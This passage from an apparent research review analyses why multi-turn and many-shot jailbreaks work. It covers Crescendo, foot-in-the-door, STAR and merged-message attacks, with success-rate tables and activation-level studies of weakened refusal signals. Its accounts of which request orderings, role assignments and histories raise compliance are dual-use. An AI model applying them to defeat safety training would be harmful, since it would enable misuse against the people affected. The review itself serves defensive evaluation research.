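This law differs from the one for repeated attempts. In the many-shot experiments, α was larger for larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability.

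The average logarithm is useful for detecting small changes in very unlikely replies, but it is not a success rate. If the negative logarithm is 0.1 for one request and 10 for another, the chances of the measured replies are 90% and 0.005%, which average 45%. The average of the two negative logarithms is 5.05, which corresponds to a chance of 0.6%. For longer replies, the probability of one exact wording can be tiny even when the model is almost certain to comply using different wording.

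### When requests respond differently

Differences between requests can't create the overall rise, but they can distort its shape. Some requests start at a higher level than others, and some respond more strongly to each added example. A simple model gives each request i its own intercept and slope:

log-odds of compliance = a_i + b_i × log₂(n + 1)

The intercept a_i is the log-odds with no examples. The slope b_i is the increase each time n + 1 doubles.

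For example, request A has an intercept of −4 and a slope of 2, and request B has an intercept of −6 and a slope of 0.75.

| Examples | Request A | Request B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.1% | 26% |
| 15 | 98% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 63 | 100% | 18% | 59% |
| 255 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average chance of compliance rises quickly, almost levels off after 15 examples, and then rises faster again. Neither request shows this pattern on its own. The model switches from refusing request A to complying with it within the first few examples, while its chance of complying with request B has only reached 50% by the 255th.

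A's odds grow by a factor of 7.4 and B's by a factor of 2.1 each time the number of examples doubles. But between 15 and 63 examples, the odds calculated from the average grow by only about 17% per doubling, so an analyst who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that examples lose most of their effect after the first 15. The averages are correct, since every row includes both requests, but they don't describe a typical request.

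Averaging over requests can similarly change the shape of the power law. If K is zero and all requests have the same α, their average follows a power law with that α, however much C varies. If α varies, the requests with the smallest values increasingly dominate the average as n grows, so the curve flattens even though no request has become less responsive. Averaging also changed the shape of the curve in the repeated attempts that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed.

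The insult results in the first table may also hide sudden changes. Ackerman and Panickssery always took the model's most likely next word, so at a given number of examples, each request produced either an acceptable reply or an inappropriate one. The seemingly gradual rise from 2% to 42% to 96% could consist entirely of requests that each switched abruptly, at different numbers of examples.

To estimate the intercepts and slopes, a tester should make each request several times at each number of examples, with a new random selection of examples each time. A random-effects regression can then estimate how a_i and b_i vary across requests and whether they are correlated. This is easier than analysing recorded conversations because the number of examples doesn't depend on the model's earlier replies, so there is no initial-conditions problem. The tester can also collect as many replies per request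 as the budget allows.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a closely related model to yes/no personality questions. In their model, the log-odds rise with a power of n instead of its logarithm, and all questions about the same personality trait share one intercept and one slope. On Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measured probabilities left out of the fitting. But they fitted the model to averages, and they note that it describes these better than the raw data. Differences in a_i and b_i between questions would produce that result, although it could have other causes.

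The shape of an average curve is also weak evidence about the mechanism. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas on seven models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. One came from a theory in which the model treats each example as evidence about which task it is doing. The others, including two versions of the power law, did not rely on that theory. All four had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models work as the theory describes.

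### Copying examples or staying consistent?

In a many-shot prompt, someone other than the model wrote the assistant's replies, as in the much shorter forged histories of 3R-Bench. The model may continue the pattern as it would continue a list of translations, without any tendency to stay consistent with its own past behaviour. Anil and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because the same power law described how models improved on ordinary quiz and reasoning questions when given more examples.

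A prompt with 256 dialogues contains more compliant replies than a prompt with five, but it also contains more prohibited requests and is much longer. Any of these differences could explain higher compliance. Choosing different dialogues can separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for compliance with a prohibited final request, compared with making the same request with no dialogues before it.

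| What the dialogues show | Imitation | Consistency with its own past | Length of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses prohibited requests | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| The assistant answers harmless questions | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| The assistant grants prohibited requests on another topic | Rises if the pattern seems general | Rises if the model treats the requests as similar | Rises |
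| Somebody else grants prohibited requests | Rises | Little change | Rises |

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) proposed defending a model with example dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. A developer sends harmful requests to a safety-trained model, records its refusals and places these exchanges before each new user's message. The refusals can therefore be the model's own words, although it wrote them in other conversations.

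Anil and colleagues added such refusals to a prompt that already contained 205 compliant dialogues, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. This tests a defence rather than the explanations above, because the compliant dialogues were still there. A written warning before and after the prompt reduced the rate to 2%. The warning also left all 205 dialogues in place, so their influence evidently depends on the text around them.

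To check that their defence did no damage, Ackerman and Panickssery built long conversations from two of the harmful sets, replacing the prohibited replies with acceptable ones. Llama 3.1 8B never gave a truly inappropriate reply to the final request in these conversations, but with 48 compliant examples it did so for 44% and 29% of the requests in the same two sets. A long series of harmful requests was therefore not enough to make this model comply, and the assistant's replies mattered. The comparison isn't perfect, because refusals are usually shorter than full answers.

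*Harmless dialogues.* In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion. They tested 50 clearly harmful requests on open Llama and Qwen models, using much longer prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments). On the Llama models, dialogues in which the assistant answered harmless questions worked at least as well as harmful ones. On some models, ordinary prose and meaningless filler text did too. The success rate also rose, fell and rose again as the prompt got longer, which doesn't fit the simple power law.

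Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters most. However, all of these prompts began with an instruction designed to get around the model's refusals. When the researchers replaced it with a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened the effect of the instruction rather than causing compliance by itself. In Jordan's much shorter conversations, a harmless exchange lowered compliance.

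Before it was trained as an assistant, Llama 3.1 8B complied more after harmful examples and resisted after harmless ones, as imitation predicts. The finished assistant showed the opposite pattern, so imitation can't fully explain the effect of these very long prompts.

*Other topics.* When the final request was about deception, Anil and colleagues found that examples of discrimination alone did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The results suggest that the number of earlier concessions isn't all that matters, and that the model generalises from varied examples, as it does in other kinds of learning from a prompt. Kim and colleagues found little difference between topics. They suggest this may be because their examples came from public datasets that the models could have seen in training.

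A chat prompt contains labels that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. Anil and colleagues swapped these labels in the insult task, so the insults appeared as the user's messages. They also tried translated labels and plain "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the curve up or down but hardly affected its slope, and they seemed to make the attack more effective. A model's need to stay consistent with its own replies can't easily explain why it would follow the example of insults attributed to the user. But after several examples, the model's internal representation of unfamiliar labels came to resemble that of the usual ones, so the model may have inferred which speaker it was supposed to be.

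Ackerman and Panickssery put the whole series of dialogues inside one user message, with invented labels. With 48 examples, the model still insulted the user in 54 to 73% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with 96 to 97% with the real labels. The attack almost stopped working for the harmful requests, with at most 1% of replies judged inappropriate. The model may give more weight to replies marked as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest a simpler reason, that a small model processes unfamiliar labels poorly, and they expect larger models to benefit less from this defence.

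Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Google's Gemma 3 internally represents statements as factual or not. A conversation about whether the model is conscious could reverse this representation for questions on that subject, while the representation of basic science facts changed little. Replaying a conversation written by a different model had a similar effect to a conversation with Gemma itself, but a science fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker one. The effect may therefore depend on the text looking like the model's own conversation, whether or not the model wrote it. The study measured internal representations, and a change in them does not necessarily change compliance.

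None of these experiments compares invented replies with matching ones that the model gave itself, so we can't tell from them how much a model's own concession adds to the effect.

### Training, filters and newer models

A defence can lower the starting level of the curve, reduce its slope, or both. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training only lowered the starting level, so an attacker needed more examples but could still succeed. Training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples had the same limitation. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B as an assistant made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough examples still brought it back.

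Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were attacks, with real or invented labels, that ended in an acceptable reply. After 48 insulting examples, 97 to 100% of the trained model's replies were acceptable, compared with 3 to 4% before training. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn an unrelated task from examples. The researchers think the training worked because the data included invented labels. Their longest prompts contained far fewer examples than those of Anil and colleagues, so the trained model might still give unacceptable replies after several hundred.

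More time to reason may also help. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when given longer to reason, without special training against them. In many cases, though not all, the attacks' success rate approached zero.

The dose curves above come from older or fairly small models, and leading models now vary widely in how well they resist attacks in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

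*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with many-shot prompts. Those with 256 examples never succeeded, but OpenAI's filters blocked them before they reached an answer, so their failure doesn't show how the model would have responded.

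## In escalating attacks, is it the concession or the sequence of requests?

In an escalating attack, the model usually answers the harmless early requests. By the time the attacker asks for the prohibited content, the transcript contains both the model's helpful replies and the attacker's carefully chosen messages. If the model complies with the last request, either could be the reason.

Crescendo and foot-in-the-door are two widely studied escalating attacks. In Crescendo, the attacker is a language model that starts with innocent questions and writes each new message based on the latest reply, often referring back to what the target model has just written. The foot-in-the-door attack, named after the psychological technique, moves towards its goal in small steps and inserts an intermediate request when the target model refuses one of them.

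As an escalating attack continues, the wording of the requests changes, the transcript contains more of the model's replies, and the attacker makes more attempts and learns what works. Comparisons between conversations and single prompts usually change several of these at once. *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, but different programs wrote the conversations and the single prompts.

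### Equal limits and stricter judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues examined how the number of attempts affects an attack's success. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also had three judges score the replies and counted a success only if all three agreed. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on GPT-5.

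| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Equal limits, own judge | Equal limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81 | 46 | 11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71 | 65 | 8 |
| X-Teaming | 57 | 32 | 25 |
| ActorBreaker | 35 | 15 | 11 |
| Crescendo | 24 | 25 | 18 |

Under equal limits, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and foot-in-the-door falls from second to last. Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly when a conversation isn't working, loses over 40% of its successes, so extra attempts explain much of its original lead.

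The choice of judge affected foot-in-the-door's measured success rate more than the attack's limits did. With its original limits, the attack succeeded on 71 to 93% of requests on four models according to its own judge, but on only 12 to 25% when all three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rates fell by only 5 to 9 points under the same rule. Foot-in-the-door is the attack based most directly on the idea that small concessions lead to larger ones, and many of its apparent successes may be replies that gave the attacker only a milder or partial version of what he wanted.

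The component that writes the messages accounted for most of the remaining variation. The two attacks that did best under strict conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both generate each message from the conversation so far. What the user says clearly matters a great deal, and seeing the model's replies may help the attacker write more effective messages.

An experiment in Li and colleagues' survey *SoK* supports this. They gave three versions of X-Teaming the same number of turns and retries. The simplest followed one fixed plan, and the most capable reasoned about the whole conversation before choosing among several plans. From the simplest version to the most capable, the attack success rate rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. More turns or retries can't explain the rise, although the most capable version had more plans as well as better judgement.

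An attacker can also do well without reading any replies. The attack in *SEMA* (2026) uses messages written in advance, and it outperformed the other attacks in the paper's tests. The model's replies may still make the sequence of requests more effective once they are in the transcript.

### Repeating a refused request

The survey's main experiment compares escalation with repetition. Li and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to four models as single direct messages. They also had an attacker repeat each request up to ten times in one conversation, rewording it slightly after each refusal. Finally, they ran the foot-in-the-door attack for up to ten turns. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

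| Model | Direct request | Repetition | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition raised the success rate only 2 to 6 percentage points above that of the direct request, while escalation raised it 39 to 62 points. Li and colleagues conclude that how an attacker organises the requests has an effect beyond that of conversation length and the number of queries. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because a single judge labelled the replies and one successful reply anywhere in the conversation counted as a success. On GPT-4o, foot-in-the-door succeeded 71% of the time in this study and 18% of the time in *MT-JailBench*, which used equal limits and three judges, though the two studies also used different requests.

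The weak effect of repetition has two possible explanations. On Llama 3, 66 requests failed when the attacker asked directly, and repeating them produced only three more successes. Each request may have about a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, even in a new conversation. Or each may have a 10% chance in a new conversation, but the refusals already in the transcript lower it to 0.5%. Under either explanation, ten more attempts at each request in the same conversation would produce about three successes.

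To tell these explanations apart, a tester could make each of the 66 requests ten times, using a new conversation each time. About three requests should succeed if the model tends to refuse them even without earlier refusals, and about 43 if earlier refusals were making it more likely to refuse. The survey doesn't include this test, and there is evidence for both explanations. In Feng and colleagues' independent attempts, the hazard fell steeply even though no refusal carried over from one attempt to the next. In 3R-Bench, forged refusals lowered compliance.

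If refusals lower later compliance, escalation may work partly by avoiding them. An attacker who starts with harmless requests gets few refusals, so escalation would work better than repeating a request even if the model's helpful replies had no effect. This would still be state dependence, but caused by refusals rather than concessions.

### Does the order of the requests matter?

In another of the survey's experiments, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed the earlier requests. They used 50 harmful final requests and a collection of questions labeled by how malicious each one is. Before the final request, they asked questions of rising severity, repeated only mild ones, or asked a mix of severities in random order. The table shows the percentage of final requests that succeeded.

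| Model | Rising severity | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

Rising severity never did worse than mild questions or a random order, but it was clearly better than both only on Llama 3. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked exactly as well. A model concedes little by answering mild questions, so the attack didn't need growing concessions on those models. Averaged over all seven models, the success rate was 89% with rising severity, 77% with mild questions and 60% with a random order.

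Order evidently matters for some models, but the experiment can't show why. A random order often puts a severe question early, and if the model refuses it, the refusal stays in the transcript. It also makes the conversation less coherent and may end with a question that has little to do with the final request. The model wrote new replies in each version, so these changed along with the order.

### Leaving out the early messages

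If an attack depends on a long series of concessions, deleting the early part of the conversation should make it fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on conversations in which an attack had succeeded. They deleted the earliest user messages, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. Their "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final user messages needed to reach the original score, within a small tolerance.

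Two automated attackers, each with a different target model, attempted 200 harmful requests in at most five turns each. In conversations of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50 to 60% of the messages. A larger test with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn conversations, where the effective horizon averaged 51% of the messages, or between two and three. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to reproduce the highest score that an unsuccessful attack had reached.

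In two-turn conversations, the effective horizon averaged 73% for one attacker and 68% for the other. It can only be 50% if the last message alone was enough, or 100% if both turns were needed. The last message alone must therefore have been enough in about 54% and 64% of these conversations. In those cases, the final request succeeded with no earlier concession in the transcript.

Wei and colleagues describe a five-turn conversation that ended in demeaning remarks about poorer people. The last message scored 4 out of 5 when sent alone and 5 when sent after the fourth. We can't attribute the extra point to a concession, because the second test added both the fourth message and the model's new reply to it.

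Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the early turns to write the later messages. In that case, the attacker learned what to write from the model's early replies, and the model itself didn't need to see them again.

### What reruns of successful attacks can miss

The earlier conversation can make an attack more likely to succeed even when the effective horizon is short. Suppose that the last message succeeds 45% of the time alone and 70% of the time after the first exchange. A researcher reruns 100 successful two-turn conversations, trying the last message alone and then, if it fails, both messages. The last message will be enough in 45 of them, and both messages will seem necessary in 38 or 39. Neither rerun will succeed in the remaining 16 or 17. The last message is therefore enough in 54% of the conversations that have an effective horizon. This matches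 the result for the first attacker, even though the first exchange raises the success rate by 25 points.

Conversations that fail in every rerun may be the ones in which a concession mattered most. If an attack succeeded because the model happened to give an unusually compliant early reply, the rerun will probably produce a less compliant one and fail. Wei and colleagues leave the effective horizon undefined when no rerun reaches the original score, so such conversations presumably drop out of the averages. If they made up a third of all two-turn successes, the last message alone would be enough in 36% of all two-turn successes rather than 54%.

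*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) removes one exchange at a time and replaces it with a note that a round of dialogue is missing. It warns that its estimates are approximate, because turns interact strongly and the gap may make the conversation unlike those the model normally sees. The method also removes the user's message together with the reply, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Putting the whole attack into one message

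In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model and combined the user's messages from each into a single message, without the model's replies. They tried three ways of formatting the list of messages. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Original conversation | One message, average of three formats | One message, best of three formats |
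|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 78 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 86 | 96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 62 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 88 | 96 |

On average, a merged message did better than the original conversation on two models and slightly worse on the other two. Ha and colleagues' headline results use the best of the three formats for each conversation, so the merged version gets three attempts and the original gets one. On Llama 3 70B, the merged version scores about 5 points below the original on average, but 4 points above it when only the best format counts.

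Attacks that people developed over many turns can therefore often succeed without any back-and-forth. But the merged message tells the model to answer the questions in order, so it has usually answered the earlier ones before it reaches the last. Those answers could influence the last one as earlier replies in a conversation would. The judge also had more text in which to find harmful content, because it scored the whole merged reply but only the final reply of the original conversation.

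Some tactics did become less effective when Ha and colleagues merged the messages. One of them asks the model to continue from its own refusal, and a merged message doesn't contain one.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers merged each Crescendo conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The attack generally still worked, which suggests that if the replies matter, it is mainly because of their content, regardless of whether they are marked as the model's own. The researchers also blocked the final reply from drawing on the earlier ones. This greatly changed the model's internal representation of the conversation in some examples but changed it little in others, where the researchers suspect that the user's messages were the main influence.

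### The case for a self-reinforcing history

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) argues that a model's own earlier replies progressively weaken its refusals. The "state" in the title depends on the whole conversation history, including the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

The STAR attack assigns a professional role, softens the original request and adapts each message to a judge's score of the model's last reply. Within seven turns, it succeeded on 74 to 96% of harmful requests across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

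The researchers then removed parts of the attack one at a time on Llama 3 8B. Removing the conversation history lowered the success rate the most, by 25.5 points. The full attack succeeded 94% of the time on the same model and requests, so it must still have worked on more than two thirds of them without any history. The history includes the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so we can't tell how much of its effect comes from the replies.

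Removing retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that without retries, refusals stay in the history and make later refusals more likely. But retries also give the attacker more attempts, and losing those attempts could also explain the drop. STAR's histories are also partly forged, because the software replaces the model's refusals with harmless substitutes before continuing.

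In a separate experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the final request fixed and changing only the history before it, so neither retries nor an attacker who adapts could affect the result. They shuffled the parts of the conversation, shortened them, kept only the last one or two, or added refusals. Shuffling, shortening and refusals all reduced compliance, and a refusal reduced it more when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first part.

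This is good evidence that the history affects the final reply, but weaker evidence that concessions do. Shuffling keeps all the earlier replies, so the drop in compliance must come from their order or from the loss of a coherent story. Keeping the last two parts of the conversation also produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, even though the longer version contained more of the earlier cooperation.

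The experiment with refusals comes closer to testing state dependence, but it has no control with a harmless passage in place of the refusal. If the histories came from successful attacks, as seems likely, the attacker had already adjusted them until they worked, and almost any interruption might make them less effective. In Jordan's experiment, even a harmless exchange lowered compliance. Replacing the first part with a refusal creates another problem, because the later parts then continue a story that the model has supposedly declined to begin.

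Measurements inside Llama 3 8B suggest that the opening of the attack matters more than a gradual build-up. An internal signal associated with refusing fell from 2.35 for the direct request to 0.13 after STAR's first turn, then to 0.08 and about zero over the next two. About 94% of the fall came with the first turn, when the role and the softened request were already in place. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a successful attack doesn't need to wear down the model's refusals gradually. A cooperative history doesn't always help the attacker. In 3R-Bench, dialogues in which the assistant had already helped with parts of a task lowered compliance.

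### Changing only the replies

A researcher could measure what the concessions contribute by sending the same scripted requests in every conversation and changing only the model's earlier replies. None of the experiments on escalating attacks above does this. The requests wouldn't need to adapt to the model's replies, since *SEMA* shows that messages written in advance can work.

The closest precedent is an experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, where Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time. They made 1,472 replacements across 237 conversations and got valid results from 1,440, so the method is practical on a large scale. But they deliberately chose conversations that had gone badly. A study of attacks should choose its scripts before anyone knows whether they succeed, or it will have the same selection problem as the reruns of successful attacks.

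Suppose a script contains three requests, each for a slightly ruder insult than the last. A researcher tests the final request by itself and after each of three versions of the first two exchanges. The results below are invented.

| Earlier conversation | Final request succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Same messages, model refused | 20% |
| Same messages, neutral replies | 40% |
| Same messages, model complied | 50% |

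With these results, the final request succeeds 40 points more often at the end of the script than alone. The user's messages account for 30 of those points, since they raise the rate from 10% to 40% even when the replies neither concede nor refuse. The concessions add the other 10. A researcher who compared only compliance with refusal would find a gap of 30 points and might credit all of it to the concessions, although 20 of those points arise because refusals lower the rate.

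The neutral replies are the hardest to write. They should neither grant nor decline the request and should be about as long as the others. Where possible, the compliant and refusing replies should come from the model itself, through branching. The user's messages also have to make sense after every kind of reply, which excludes messages that refer to what the model has just written, as Crescendo's often do.

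To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 50%, the experiment would need about 390 conversations in each of those two groups, and more if the effect varies from script to script.

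## Why would an earlier yes matter inside the model?

An earlier reply becomes part of the transcript, where its text could raise compliance in several ways. Suppose a model has called the user a bozo and he now asks it to call him a jerk.

The model may continue the pattern, because the most likely next line in an exchange of insults is another insult. It may infer from its earlier use of "bozo" what kind of assistant is speaking and write what such an assistant would write next. It may treat its earlier reply as evidence that the request is acceptable, perhaps because the conversation is a joke. If the earlier reply contained the word "jerk", the model could copy it. The conversation may also weaken an internal signal that normally triggers a refusal, and any of the other explanations could work by weakening that signal.

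The table shows how each explanation, taken alone, predicts that compliance will change.

| Explanation | After a yes to an unrelated request | After a refusal of the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the pattern | Rises if the requests look alike | Falls |
| Inferring the kind of assistant | Rises if a stricter assistant would have refused | Falls |
| Evidence that the request is acceptable | Little change | Falls |
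| Reusing content | No change | Little change |
| Weaker refusal signal | Rises if the signal stays weak | Falls if the signal stays strong |

### Reading a concept from activations

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. To find a concept such as refusal, researchers average the activations from prompts the model refuses, do the same for prompts it answers, and subtract the second average from the first to get a refusal direction. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto this direction gives a score, which is higher when the activations are more like those of refused prompts.

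Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction affects behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that removing it from the activations can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and amplifying it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

A refusal score that falls during a conversation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the model's activations while keeping the text the same. The lower score may cause the model to comply, or the text may separately lower the score and raise compliance, and only the experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

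### The trace of an earlier answer

In the experiment on simple yes/no questions, which covered 22 open models, Armstrong compared the activations after an inserted "Yes" with those after an inserted "No" to find a direction that represents the earlier answer. Removing that direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained as assistants. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect, at least for these mild questions and inserted answers.

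An earlier yes often made the next yes less likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the chance of another yes for only 19% of question pairs. Some of this effect makes sense, since a model that has called chess a sport should be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But in one small Qwen model, that share rose from 12% to 81% when the developer's instructions were to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The questions were the same, so their content alone can't explain the change.

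Training also changed how often an earlier yes made another more likely. In Mistral 7B, this happened for 93% of pairs before the model was trained as an assistant and for 48% afterwards. Evidently, two models can both keep a clear trace of their last answer but respond to it in opposite ways.

### Do harmful replies come to look harmless?

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined five conversations in which Crescendo, the attack that starts with innocent questions, succeeded. The researchers trained classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations, with 2,400 single exchanges of each kind. The classifiers labelled more than 99% of tokens correctly on exchanges not used in training.

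The researchers then varied how many of the earlier exchanges came before the final, harmful reply in each conversation. As they included more exchanges, the classifiers labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added exchange. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 8B and in a version with extra training to interrupt harmful output.

The paper suggests that each message lacks an explicitly harmful context, so the activations stay in a "benign" region and the model complies. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The final reply was already written, so the experiment shows how the model represents a harmful reply, not what made it write one. All five conversations were successful attacks, and the researchers did not add unrelated harmless exchanges for comparison. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up some other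 difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise factual answers from Gemma 3's activations, using questions with no earlier conversation. They then added a short conversation before the questions, in which the user says it is "opposite day" and the assistant gives two reversed answers. With this conversation included, the classifier rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It had probably learned to recognise the answer that suited the conversation, which is usually the true one.

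The falling refusal score in the STAR attack has a similar problem, because the attacker's role-play and wording changed along with the model's replies. Li and colleagues note that harmless conversations, such as technical discussions, also have low refusal scores, so a low score late in a conversation doesn't show that anything has weakened the model's defences.

When the harmful request stays the same, one earlier exchange seems to change the refusal signal very little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector based on a refusal score, which flagged 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% when the model had first answered a harmless question on the same topic. The signal might weaken more if the model had already complied with a harmful request.

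### A statement, a question and a "Yes"

The best causal evidence about a weakened refusal signal comes from an experiment on the user's wording. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared requests containing a harmful claim written as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". With a mild insult, these would be "You're a jerk.", "You're a jerk?" and "You're a jerk? Yes." The paper uses "commitment" to mean whether the message endorses the claim. Phrasing the claim as a question removes the endorsement, and adding "Yes" restores it. The "Yes" is part of the user's message, and the model has not promised anything or given in earlier.

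They tested 108 sets of matching requests on the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes". In a separate analysis of 105 samples, turning the statement into a question lowered the refusal score in 99, and adding "Yes", which restored the statement's meaning, recovered only 63% of the drop.

For the causal test, Xu and colleagues used only 13 cases, chosen because the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. They kept the text of the question and its "Yes" but replaced part of the model's activations with the values from the statement. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. When they restored only the part of the difference that matched the original shift from statement to question, it refused in 11. When they also removed that part's component along the refusal direction,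 it refused in only one.

In these cases, the weaker refusal signal helped cause the compliance. But the thirteen cases were selected because they showed the effect, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model's own concession weakens the signal. It does make that more plausible, because it shows that later words may only partly undo what earlier words did to the signal.

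### Opening words within one reply

A model also uses the words it has already written in a reply as input for the next ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Refusals typically began with phrases such as "I cannot", and the rest of the reply followed from that opening. Even models without safety training gave fewer harmful replies when the researchers began the reply with a refusal.

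A reply that opens with compliance is also less likely to turn into a refusal, because it has already passed the point where refusing was most likely. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tested 100 harmful requests with compliant openings of increasing length and still described this as a serious vulnerability of most safety training.

This momentum does not necessarily carry over into the next reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through harmful replies. Activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply grew longer, while activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal. Every new reply begins with this marker, which may help explain why models in recorded conversations so often comply once and then refuse.

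In models that reason before answering, the written reasoning can also make further compliance more likely. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) suppressed a reasoning model's refusal signal and let it write new reasoning, and the model then complied with 94% of requests. With the new reasoning but without the suppression, it still complied with 48%. Suppressing the signal while keeping the original reasoning produced only 39 to 43% compliance. The decision therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, which matters for the next turn if that reasoning stays in the transcript.

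### Does the assistant's character drift?

Developers train a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, although it can imitate many others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews the idea that this character is not fully specified, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. If so, a few odd replies might lead the model to continue as a different character.

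In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how the character of three open models changed during conversations. They recorded each model's activations while it played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and compared them with its activations as an ordinary assistant. The difference gave them a direction for measuring how close the model was to its assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature.

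The drift did not seem to build up by itself. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position, although the conversation so far also shapes what the user writes.

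They also tested whether a change of character leads to harmful replies. The models answered a harmless question in an assigned role and then received an unrelated harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This doesn't show that the first reply influenced the second, because the instruction to play the role was still in the transcript and could have affected both. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant character.

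Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the model. When they stopped its activations from moving too far from the assistant character, harmful replies to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on four benchmarks. The character a model plays therefore affects compliance in such attacks. They did not test whether one concession changes the character enough to matter.

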